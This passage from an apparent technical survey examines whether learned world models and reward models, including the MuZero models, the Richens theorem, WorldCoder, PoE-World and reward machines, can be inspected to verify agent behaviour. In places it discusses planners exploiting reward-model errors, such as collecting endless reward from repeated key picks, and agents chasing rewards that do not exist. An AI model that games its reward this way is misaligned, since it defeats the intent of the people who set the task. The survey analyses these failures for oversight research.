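Planning requires less than that. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), asked only that the model give every policy its correct long-run value. The best policy in such a model is also the best in the real environment, yet many different models qualify. If the corridor had a lamp that never affected the reward, a qualifying model could make the lamp behave in any way. A tool might then prove that the agent always leaves the lamp off, and the proof would be worthless. MuZero has the same problem because, under mild assumptions, its training reduces an upper bound on this kind of model error. A symbolic world model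 fitted to recorded next states at least has to reproduce the lamp's recorded behaviour.

Trained systems also fall short of the weaker target. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared predicted with actual rewards. The predictions were accurate over short sequences, deteriorated over longer ones, and were worst for actions the agent would rarely choose. When the researchers removed the policy prior and the value network, leaving only the model to guide the search, the search failed completely in two of the three tasks and worked partially in the third. They infer that the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. Predicting what MuZero will do would therefore require analysing the prior and the model together.

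*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained a decoder that turns MuZero's hidden states back into pictures of the game. In two board games, the decoded positions followed the real ones over long sequences, with some mistakes. In three Atari games, they matched for only about five steps, the length used in training. MuZero still played well because its search compensated for many of the errors, although very large searches made it play worse. Training with the decoder had little overall effect on playing strength, so making hidden states at least partly readable to people need not weaken the agent.

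### A theorem about agents without an explicit model

Model-free agents have no separate world model to inspect. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, one can infer the transition probabilities of its environment from its choices, whatever its internal design.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the full state and be able to reach any state from any other. The corridor fails the last condition because the agent can never lose the key. It would meet the condition if reaching the goal sent the agent back to cell 0 without the key and with the door locked, but not if the lock could also jam permanently. The theorem therefore excludes environments with irreversible events, and many of the accidents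 that safety checks are supposed to prevent are irreversible.

The agent is given a goal rather than a reward function, and it chooses each action deterministically from the goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach cell 5, then open the door", or several sequences joined by "or". Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, for example, it succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent.

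Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then yield an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

### Either-or questions

The proof contains a method for finding the estimate. Suppose each attempt to open the corridor's door works with probability 0.7. We want to find this number by watching what the agent does. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

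- move left first, then try the lock 50 times, with at most k successes;
- move right first, then try the lock 50 times, with more than k successes.

There is no time limit, so the agent can always return to a locked door and try again. It can't influence how often the lock opens, so it can only bet on the more likely alternative. Its first move shows which one it picked.

As k increases, the more likely alternative changes from the second to the first. We raise k from 0 until the agent switches its choice from the second to the first. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, 35, which gives the correct estimate of 35/50 = 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch at 34, 35 or 36, which gives an estimate between 0.68 and 0.72. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and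 outcome gives an estimate of the whole transition model.

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (trying the lock, then getting the required outcome) and the first move adds one, so 50 attempts give a depth of n = 101. At this depth, with P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.071 when δ = 0 and 0.1 when δ = 0.5. The bound can be rather loose. For the lock with δ = 0.5, it allows an error of 0.092, although the actual error can't exceed 0.02.

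Rare events are harder to estimate. With P = 0.01 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred makes the key slip out of the agent's hand and back to cell 3. The chance of 50 attempts without a slip is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so a perfect agent bets on no slips and the estimate is 0. The same happens for any event with a probability below about 1.4%. A model checker run on the recovered probabilities would wrongly verify that the key never slips, although it has about a 40% chance of slipping within 50 attempts.

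Deeper goals reduce the error, but slowly. Even with a perfect agent, guaranteeing an error of at most half the true probability takes 396 attempts for an event with P = 0.01, and about four million for a one-in-a-million event. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may never have to learn such rare transitions. These transitions still matter to an overseer worried about rare disasters.

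### The experiment, and agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. With goals of depth 50, the mean error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. For comparison, the true probabilities of the possible outcomes averaged at least 0.2. For the agents trained on 10,000 steps, increasing the goal depth from 100 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.032 to 0.031, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own misjudgement of the environment.

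Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked, and its error fell roughly as 1/√n. This is encouraging because real agents also fail at some goals. However, the agents in the experiment were model-based. Each estimated transition probabilities from its data and planned with them, so although the method used only their actions, those actions came from a model that it could recover. Whether the method would work on a neural network trained without such a model is still an open question.

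*World Models in Pieces* (2026) also addresses agents that handle some parts of an environment better than others. Its guarantee requires competence only at goals built around one particular transition, so it can cover the parts an agent handles well without covering the rest.

The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next state and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, if the agent can try the lock with either hand and both hands work equally often, either choice is optimal whether the lock opens 1% or 99% of the time. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent trained for a single task, as many game-playing agents are, because we can't give such an agent goals and so can't ask it either-or questions.

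### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise their actions or see only part of the state, as many do.

Random choices can hide what an agent knows. An agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin at every either-or question and pick the likelier alternative half the time. This would meet its failure rate, but its choices would carry no information. Cifuentes therefore requires δ < 0.5, and the bound is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. With 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, it is about 0.18 instead of 0.09.

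The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. An agent that moves at random will eventually try the lock as often as the goal requires, so only the first move takes any knowledge. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result could fail, because a perfect agent would need to know nothing about the transitions when every state looks the same. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also break the result, since moving at random would no longer be a good strategy.

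Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals the agent has to master. A goal such as "at most 35 successes in 50 attempts" consists of an enormous number of sequences joined by "or", one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes's version uses goals with only two sequences, and its error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than 1/√n. In the lock example, a perfect agent might have to choose between ten failures in a row and r successes in a row. It prefers the successes up to r = 33 and the failures from r = 34, which places P between 0.697 and 0.701.

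That precision depends on assuming the agent is close to optimal at some very unlikely goals. Ten failures in a row, for example, have a probability of about six in a million. An agent would hardly ever achieve such a goal during training, and nobody could check by trial and error that it was close to optimal at it. The assumption covers fewer goals than before, but some of them are much further from anything an agent is likely to have practised.

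### Information in a policy and a model in use

What these methods recover is a table of probabilities. The experiment's small environment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, and the corridor with 30 added switches would have more than 10²¹. Someone also has to name the states in advance, because the goals refer to them, so the method can't reveal that an agent keeps track of something nobody thought of. A rule such as "the door opens only with the key" would show up as a pattern across many entries, and turning that pattern into a program would be a separate task. (Other researchers extract programs and automata from trained networks directly.)

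The table has no reward model either. The person asking the questions supplies the goals, so the answers do not show what the agent would pursue on its own. The table would omit the corridor's most important fault, the reward for repeated picks.

A policy can also contain information about the environment without using it as a model. For example, an agent could be just a list of the best action for every possible goal and history. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from this list by asking either-or questions, yet no part of it predicts a next state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, and leaves open whether the agent plans with it. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes their result more accurately than "need".

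Anyone who wants to correct an agent can change its behaviour by editing a planner's program, but editing a recovered table has no effect on the agent. To show that an agent uses a model, researchers have to intervene inside it, much as Zhang did with neural world models. For a policy network, this means shifting its activations and checking whether its actions change as expected.

It is also unclear whether the table represents the environment or the agent's beliefs about it. The theorem assumes an agent that is competent in the real environment, so the method recovers the real probabilities. An overseer could often measure those directly and might be more interested in where the agent is mistaken. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. But this result assumes that the agent has such a model,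 which the original theorem does not. An agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may not meet the assumptions of either version, and probes of its activations could then find knowledge that its choices do not reveal.

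## Experiments that learn transition models as programs

When an agent learns its world model as a program, researchers don't have to recover a program from the model later. Since 2024, most of these experiments have used a large language model to write the program. The programs range from a single Python function to hundreds of weighted rules, and some are much easier to analyse than others.

### One deterministic program

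The simplest transition model of this kind is one Python function that returns a single next state. In WorldCoder, by Tang and colleagues, a state is a set of objects with names, positions and properties such as "locked". After ten actions, GPT-4 writes a first version of the function, and a separate one for the reward. Whenever the code fails to reproduce a recorded step, GPT-4 receives the code and some of the failed steps and revises it. A selection rule favours repairing versions that fit more of the data or have had few repairs so far, so the version repaired isn't always the latest. The agent plans with the current version and takes a random action 5% of the time.

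In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder learned a program from 50 actions that also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps for levels with two boxes. GPT-4 almost certainly knew Sokoban from its training data, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, but a language model that chose the moves itself solved only about 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a modified game with teleportation gates that stop working when a box blocks them. It couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner rather than the program.

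They also prove a bound on the number of actions the agent needs to reach its goal. Let D be the largest number of steps between any two states, and let K be the size of the largest set of observations in which each one could still contradict some program that explains all the others. If the language can express the true rules, the planner is optimal, and the learner only accepts programs under which the goal is reachable, the agent reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions, because there can be at most K contradictions and each takes at most D actions to find. With D = 20 and K = 30, the bound is 620 actions.

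The bound covers reaching the goal, not learning the whole environment. An agent that plans with its program tests the predictions its plans rely on. It will try a shortcut that the program wrongly includes and find the error, but it won't plan to use a real shortcut that the program omits, so it would discover that one only if a random action happened to reveal it.

Dainese, Merler and colleagues published a similar method in 2024 that repeatedly generates and edits code. According to *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the method searches over the edits with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on branches that have gone well so far. Rodionov's coding agents also write models in this form.

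All the methods that work on the corridor program can in principle work on a deterministic Python function. But the function loops over a list of objects, and a checker usually has to fix the length of that list. A proof that no box passes through a wall in levels with two boxes doesn't automatically cover levels with three.

A deterministic function also can't represent chance. Khan and colleagues ran WorldCoder in a survival game with many random events and had its program rank the true next state against several impossible ones. The program ranked the true state first in 0.0% of cases, compared with 8.5% for random guessing.

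### A weighted product of small programs

*PoE-World* replaces the single function with hundreds of small programs. The language model GPT-4o reads short stretches of a recorded Atari game and writes programs that each describe one effect, such as how a player moves when touching a ladder. The system then weights the programs to make the recorded steps as probable as possible and deletes those with weights below 0.01. For Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with ropes, ladders and skulls, the resulting model has more than 4,000 lines of code.

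Each program returns a probability for every possible value of a variable. Most of the probability goes to the value the program names, and the rest is spread over the others as noise. A program whose condition isn't met gives all values the same probability. The model raises each program's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them, and rescales the result to add up to 1:

p(value) ∝ p₁(value)^θ₁ × p₂(value)^θ₂ × …

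Suppose a player presses "right" while touching a wall, and the next horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. Program A predicts a speed of 2 when the player presses "right", and program B predicts a speed of 0 when the player touches a wall.

| Next speed | Program A | Program B | Combined, weights 1 and 1 | Combined, weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6% | 1% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 47% | 88% |
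| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 11% |

In the last column, the speed of 0 gets 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, the speed of 2 gets 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, and the speed of −2 gets 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Dividing each by their sum, 0.073, gives the percentages. With equal weights, speeds of 0 and 2 are equally likely, so the model doesn't predict whether the wall stops the player. With a weight of 2 for program B, it predicts that the wall usually does. Reading the two programs wouldn't reveal this difference, because it comes from the weights.

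Adding more programs can reverse the result. In this example, the odds of moving right against standing still are 8^(a − b), where a is the total weight of the active programs that predict a speed of 2 and b is the total weight of those that predict 0. Suppose we add three programs, each with weight 0.5. One predicts that a player who was moving right keeps moving right, another that a conveyor belt carries the player right, and the third that a player landing from a jump keeps its direction. If all three apply at the wall, a rises from 1 to 2.5 while b stays at 2, and the model gives a 74% chance that the player walks into the wall. The wall program hasn't changed, none of the others mentions walls, and each may be right about the cases it came from. To predict what the model will do in a situation, a reader has to find every program that applies and add up the weights for each speed.

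A tool can compute this sum for any given state. Invariants are harder to check, because the noise gives every value a nonzero probability. A model checker would report that the player can pass through a wall, so it is more useful to compute how likely that is.

The system also learns hard constraints to rule out impossible scenes completely. A predicted scene has to satisfy only one of them, so we can't tell from one constraint alone which scenes the model rules out. For example, one constraint in Montezuma's Revenge requires the player's body to line up with the centre of a rope, but a scene that violates it can still pass by satisfying another.

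The learner starts from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and then plays for at most 3,000 steps. In Pong, where an even game scores 0, its planner averaged −12.3, which is a clear loss but better than the −17.0 of a planner using WorldCoder's single program and the −20.7 of random play. PPO, a standard model-free method, needed more than a million steps to overtake the planner, but reached a score of 17 after 20 million.

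In Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward comes from collecting a key, which takes at least 100 actions. The planner collected the key, but PPO never did, even after 20 million steps. The planner had several attempts with each learned model, and five of nine succeeded. Its search also measured the distance to the goal object, which helped it.

On random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicted the whole next frame correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder, whose program had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly. The model also predicted 76% of the properties of moving objects correctly. Although the model usually got some detail wrong, the planner could still work with it, probably in part because the planner could change its plan. In this game, it made a new plan in 40% of the cases where the current one stopped working. Removing the hard constraints reduced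 the planner's successes from five in nine to two in nine, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. Nine attempts are too few to establish the size of this effect, but other experiments show a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness.

### Laws with preconditions

OneLife, by Khan and colleagues, also multiplies weighted predictions, but each of its rules, called laws, has an explicit precondition that determines whether the law applies. Each law also has an effect that gives probabilities for a few variables. The prediction for a variable uses only the laws that apply and concern that variable.

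The training data come from a single episode of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model explores the game without rewards or goals. It starts with the information that such games contain enemies, resources and tools, but without the rules of this one. For every change between one state and the next, a language model, given a separate prompt, writes a law that would explain the change. Fitting the laws' weights then removes most of the influence of wrong laws.

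Khan and colleagues tested the result in scenarios written to cover every main mechanic of the game. At each step, the model ranked 7 to 11 candidate next states, of which one was the true state and the rest were impossible, such as one where a tool is made without materials. OneLife put the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the weights were fitted PoE-World's way. OneLife also scored higher in 16 of 23 scenarios on a second measure, which takes into account how near the top the true state was ranked. Both methods used OneLife's exploration and laws, so they differed only in how the weights were fitted. The difference in results is a little puzzling, because a PoE-World program that doesn't apply gives all values equal probability and should cancel out of the product.

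An accuracy of 18.7% is low for a model that someone might want to verify. The next states OneLife generated needed almost nine corrections each on average, out of about 150 elements. Most elements don't change in any one step, so getting the others right is weak evidence of accuracy. Generated states were slightly more accurate without fitted weights.

The model was still good enough to compare plans. For each of three tasks, Khan and colleagues wrote a good plan and a bad one. In one task, the good plan was to make a sword before fighting zombies, and the bad plan was to fight them unarmed. Simulating both plans in the model identified the better one in all three tasks. Guessing would do the same one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but weak.

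Preconditions make some analyses easier. A solver can list the laws that apply in a given state, or find a state in which two laws apply and make conflicting predictions. To find what can reduce the player's health, a reader only has to check the laws that mention health.

Another limitation of OneLife and PoE-World is that they predict each variable separately. Suppose the corridor's lock opens with probability 0.7 and keeps the key when it does. The agent then ends up with an open door and no key 70% of the time, and a closed door and the key 30%. A model that treats the door and the key as independent gets both individual probabilities right, but it also predicts a closed door and no key with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model checker would report that the agent can get stuck forever, which never happens in the real corridor.

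### Game simulators with hidden information

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write complete game simulators. The model received the rules in plain English and five recorded games. The program had to provide the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and what each player can see. Every recorded step became an automatic test, and the model revised the program until it passed every test or the budget ran out.

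Learning simulators as programs worked well for five games in which players see the full game state, including backgammon and two games invented for the experiment. A planner using the learned simulators played about as well as one using the true rules.

In card games, a planner also has to account for hidden cards. Lehrach and colleagues therefore asked for an inference function, which takes a player's observations and returns a complete game history that could have produced them. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires a similar function. To test it, the system replays the returned history in the simulator and checks that the player would have made the same observations.

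Passing this test shows that the history is possible but not that the function returns each history as often as it should. For example, if a player holds the king in a game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a function that always gives the opponent the jack would pass every test, although the queen is just as likely. The planner would then choose moves without accounting for the possibility that the opponent holds the queen.

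When the training data included the hidden cards, the simulators predicted at least 98% of new steps correctly in four of the five card and bargaining games. In the fifth, gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure, accuracy was 79% according to the paper's text and 75% according to its table. In nine of the ten games, the planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. In gin rummy, the planner did so mainly because Gemini played badly.

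Lehrach and colleagues also tried a harder version in which even the training data left out the hidden cards. The tests could then check only whether the simulator and the inference function together reproduced the observations. The share of new observations that the inference function explained correctly fell from 100% to 67% in a bargaining game and from 54% to 10% in gin rummy.

An analysis can also establish less in this version, because no test checks the program's hidden variables against the real hidden cards. The language model can invent any hidden state that fits the observations, so a variable called `opponent_hand` might not represent the opponent's hand, and a proof about it might not apply to the real cards. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that this freedom allowed simpler programs and explains why the planner did better at one of the games.

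A simulator can predict every step correctly and still be wrong about what players know. Aguilar Martín asked a language model to write a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board, but left the hiding rule out of the instructions. The program predicted every next state correctly but produced the right view for a player only 2% of the time.

It is also unclear how much these systems learn from the recorded games. When Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak rule of his board game out of the instructions, GPT-5.4 models never recovered it, even from extra examples chosen to show it. He concludes that they translate rules into code but don't infer them. That seems too general, because WorldCoder learned how its teleportation gates work without a written rule. But the gates have an obvious effect whenever someone uses them, whereas the tiebreak seldom decides a random game. Written rules can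 therefore be the main source of the rare conditions that matter most in a safety check.

A simulator divided into separate functions is easier to analyze. Dependency analysis can check whether the function that produces one player's view reads the other player's cards before the game reveals them. The functions are also deterministic, with all randomness coming from an explicit "chance" player, so a probabilistic model checker could check small games directly.

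### Environments described in text

PatchWorld, by Bai and colleagues, learns a program only from text logs of actions and replies in seven environments, including a maze, the word game Wordle, a simulated online shop and household chores. The logs never give the true state, so the program keeps its own record of it, such as which drawers are open and what they contain. One function updates this record after an action, another predicts the reply, and a third corrects the record when the real reply arrives.

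The language model that writes the program receives at most 60 recorded steps, selected so that most types of action appear with both successes and failures. It then repairs the program using examples of wrong predictions, and the system accepts a repair only if it reduces errors on a separate set of logs. Without the balanced selection, the success rate of one version fell from 72.9% to 60.0%, probably because the sample contained too few failures to show when an action doesn't work.

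Bai and colleagues compared a version that contains only the program with one that adds a table of replies copied from the training logs, which it uses when exactly the same situation comes up again. With the table, the overlap between predicted and real replies rose from 0.57 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent's success rate fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. A neural model trained to predict replies reached an overlap of 0.85 but a success rate of only 63.5%. A reply can contain many words that are the same whatever the agent does, and predicting those words doesn't help the agent choose what to do.

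The 76.4% success rate makes the program look more useful than it was. A language model suggested the possible actions and made the final choice after reading the program's predictions, and a similar agent without any world model succeeded 74.4% of the time. In the household environment, adding the program lowered the success rate from 17.5% to 6.0%. The program's clearest benefit is that it saves tokens, because it makes predictions without a language model. An agent that used a language model to make predictions needed about 64,000 tokens per task.

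We could not predict what the agent will do even from a complete analysis of the program, because a language model makes the final choice. The correction step also accepts any text, so a checker with no information about the environment has to treat every reply as possible, and few statements about the program's record would remain true under that assumption. Someone would first have to specify which replies are possible, which is a large part of what the program was supposed to learn.

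### Programs combined with neural networks

Some models are only partly symbolic. *Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Hernández Cano, Perroni-Scharf et al., 2025) presents SWMPO, which learns an automaton, a set of modes with rules for switching between them. A vehicle that crosses land and water, for example, would have a mode for each. Within each mode, a neural network predicts how the vehicle moves. SWMPO learns these networks from recorded data, uses a small library of them to build an automaton for each new environment, and then trains a policy in the combined model.

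Hernández Cano and colleagues work with continuous, non-visual measurements and don't label the modes in advance. They report that SWMPO matched or outperformed earlier methods in simulated environments but still needs testing in more realistic ones.

A model checker can use the automaton to find which modes can follow which, or whether every route to one mode passes through another. It can't determine how far the vehicle drifts in water without analysing the network for that mode. The modes also have no names, so a person has to work out that mode 2 means water, and any conclusion about water depends on that judgement.

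In Concept-Grounded World Models, introduced in October 2026 by Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, people write all the rules, and the system learns only to identify what is in an image. A neural network, the encoder, takes a picture of a grid and estimates for each cell whether it contains the agent, a wall, lava or some other object. The system then applies the rules to predict what happens next. Under one rule, for example, an agent that moves right ends up in the next cell unless that cell contains a wall.

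Each training sequence of images comes with only a few yes-or-no labels, such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal, and no labels for individual images. Training adjusts the encoder until its readings agree with these labels and with the rules. Fifty sequences were enough for almost perfect recognition. LeWorldModel, a purely neural model, recognised the objects in single images just as well once the researchers had fitted a probe using the true labels. But its predictions got worse with every further step, while those of the rules stayed correct.

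In a puzzle where the agent slides across ice, the planner using the rules solved every test level, and the neural model solved 69.1%. When plans could be no longer than the shortest solution, the planner still solved every level, while the neural model solved 3.6%. In another test, where a door began to open and close at every step, the planner solved 94.9% of levels and the neural model 7.2%. This comparison favors the planner, because the researchers gave it the new rule for the door and didn't retrain the neural model, but it shows the advantage of rules that people can replace.

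*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) presents a system that learns from partly masked images when actions are possible and what they change. Its experiments cover six planning domains, such as stacking blocks, with 70 to 2,250 training sequences in each. The first image is never masked, and the system also gets a description of the final state.

### Correct rules and a misread image

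Andreoni and colleagues write that any plan their system finds is automatically safe, because the rules end the episode when the agent touches lava. This is true inside the model, but the planner receives only the first image of each episode. If the encoder labels a lava cell as floor, the planner may choose a route across it. A tool could then validly prove that the route avoids every cell marked as lava, even though the agent would walk into lava.

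Analyzing the rules cannot reveal an encoder error, because the rules only determine what follows from the state the encoder gives them. A proof about the rules covers every possible starting state, so it cannot show whether the encoder produced the right one.

Small error rates also add up. If an encoder reads each cell correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a whole grid of 100 cells correctly about 90% of the time.

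An encoder can satisfy the rules by misreading the images. Under one rule, if the agent moves right but stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. The encoder could satisfy this rule by learning what walls look like, or by never detecting the agent, which makes the rule true in every image. Andreoni and colleagues had to design the training procedure to prevent this, and without that measure the encoder learned to recognise the objects poorly. When they gave an older method, NeSy-MM, the same rules and labels, it learned to recognise only some of the objects, and its initial mistakes carried through all later predictions.

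*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) warns that if the encoder assigns a state to the wrong symbol, and that symbol earns a reward, the agent may pursue a reward that doesn't exist.

Evidence about the encoder has to come from tests on labelled images. These tests give an error rate on similar images, which is useful but much weaker than a proof.

### Named objects and nearby tests

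These experiments show that programs can be learned from little data, but most of the experiments start from a description of the world that people prepared.

| System | What the learner received | Main training data | Tests in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Named objects with discrete properties | 50 actions in Sokoban | More boxes, new goals |
| PoE-World | Named objects with positions and speeds | Under 1,000 frames, then up to 3,000 steps | Rearranged levels |
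| OneLife | The complete state of the game | One episode | Scripted scenarios for each mechanic |
| Game simulators | Written rules and, usually, the hidden cards | Five recorded games | Games with stronger players |
| PatchWorld | Text replies and a description of the environment | Logs of a language-model agent | New episodes from the same environments |
| Concept-Grounded World Models | Images and a complete set of rules | 50 to 3,200 sequences | More lava, a changed door |

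Preparing this description can take a lot of work. PoE-World gets its objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the memory of the Atari game. The tool wasn't reliable enough, and the researchers had to correct it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. Khan and colleagues rewrote Crafter to make its complete state available. A robot has no such memory to read, so it would need an encoder, with the weaknesses described above.

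A learned program is readable partly because its variables have names like `player` and `ladder`, and in most of these experiments the names came from people or from a tool. The names also help the language model apply what it learned in training, such as what ladders are for. Replacing them with meaningless codes would show how much of the learning depends on this prior information. In an unfamiliar environment, someone would have to decide what the objects are before any of these methods could start, and a badly chosen set of variables could leave out an important one.

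Most of these papers describe their models as interpretable but mainly measure prediction accuracy, game scores and cost. Tang and colleagues print their Sokoban program and call it human-understandable, which it may well be, but they don't test this with readers. Andreoni and colleagues come closest to measuring interpretability, by checking whether each named concept matches what is in the image. Their check doesn't test whether a person can predict the model's behaviour or notice a missing rule.

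Accuracy tests also tend to stay close to the training data. In Pong, *PoE-World* found that all methods predicted frames from random play about equally well, because a random player rarely hits the ball, so the frames hardly test the rules for hitting it. PatchWorld's test logs come from the same kind of agent as its training logs. Lehrach and colleagues made their test harder by including games in which a planner chose the moves, and Khan and colleagues wrote scenarios for events that seldom happen by chance. Like Aguilar Martín's check with a trusted planner, both tests need someone who already knows the true rules.

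## Experiments with reward models written as programs

The second pick in the corridor showed that a planner will exploit a reward model's errors, even if they affect only a few states. Someone who wants to know what a planning agent pursues should therefore start with its reward model.

Learning a reward model also differs from learning a transition model. The learner observes the next state after every action, but in many tasks nobody has written down a reward, so the learner has to infer one from people's judgements, an expert's behaviour or a description of the task.

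### Trees fitted to preferences

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to a step, such as whether the altitude is below 50, until it reaches a leaf that holds a reward. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) introduced a way to learn such trees from choices between pairs of trajectories, which are recorded stretches of behaviour. Each test compares one feature with a threshold. Rules that combine many features are far harder to interpret, according to *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

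The method first scores each trajectory, giving preferred trajectories higher scores. A leaf's reward is the average score per step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by how many of the leaf's steps each one contributed. If three of a leaf's four steps come from a trajectory that averages −1 per step, and the fourth comes from one that averages −0.2, the leaf's reward is (−3 − 0.2)/4 = −0.8. The original method then adds questions that reduce the variation in estimated reward within each leaf, and finally prunes the tree.

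Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, instead added whichever question most reduced the number of wrongly predicted preferences, which gave better results. They tested both versions on three tasks in an aircraft simulator, with 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories. The preferences came from a simulated judge with a known reward function, so the researchers could compare each tree with that function. On a scale where 0 means planning with the true reward and 1 means acting at random, the new version's trees had median scores of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05. Neural networks did better on all three tasks.

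The researchers inspected their best tree, which had 17 leaves, for a task called Chase, in which the agent follows another aircraft at a set distance. The tree contained the correct altitude threshold, below which the true reward is strongly negative. But the ideal distance was 20 and its smallest distance threshold was 43.3, so the tree gives the same reward at distances of 20 and 40 if nothing else changes. One leaf also gave too much reward for being more than 73 away. They traced this error to a single step of one good trajectory, because the leaf's reward was that trajectory's average score.

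The same errors in a neural network would not be traceable in this way. A reader could also notice the leaf based on a single step without knowing the true reward. The missing distance is harder to spot, because a reader who didn't know the correct value might assume that 43.3 was intended.

These trees need named features such as altitude. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) presents trees that learn directly from images, but a specification is harder to state about pixels than about altitude.

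### Reward machines

A tree computes the reward for each step separately, so it can't reward an agent for completing stages in order unless the state records which stages are complete. A reward machine, which is an automaton with a few internal states, adds this memory. Events in the environment move it between those states and determine the reward.

A machine for the corridor needs three states: no key yet, key collected, and goal reached. The first pick moves it to the second state and gives a reward of 1. In the second state, picking has no effect, so the agent can't collect endless reward. A model checker can combine the machine with a finite transition model and search the result.

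Learning algorithms look for a small reward machine that reproduces recorded sequences of events and rewards. Noisy rewards make this difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that no machine can reproduce two episodes in which the same events gave different rewards. Even without such contradictions, a machine that fits the noise tends to become impractically large. Averaging rewards over repeated episodes helps, but only if the agent can repeat episodes on demand.

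A successful agent can also produce poor training data. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out that an agent exploiting a known reward machine mostly records near-optimal paths, with few of the dead ends and unfinished attempts that a learner needs. The proposed system adds examples generated from the existing machine. This preserves what the machine already contains, probably including its mistakes, because the generated examples can't contradict it.

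Some methods need no recorded rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a reward machine from the states an agent visits and the agent's policy, and demonstrates this in small grid worlds. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) does something similar for an optimal policy. This could supply the reward model missing from the transition table that Richens and colleagues' method recovers, although few real agents are optimal.

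### Reward code written by language models

Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2023, established the use of language models to write reward code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes how Eureka reads an environment's source code, writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, and revises the code using a summary of the training statistics. Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Text2Reward, which can also use human feedback, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. These results measure how well the trained agents perform, which can be tested without understanding the code.

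In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why reward code written by language models goes wrong. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write additional rewards for grid worlds, including one where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Without additional rewards, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time. With the first draft of the code, they succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, but results varied widely between runs.

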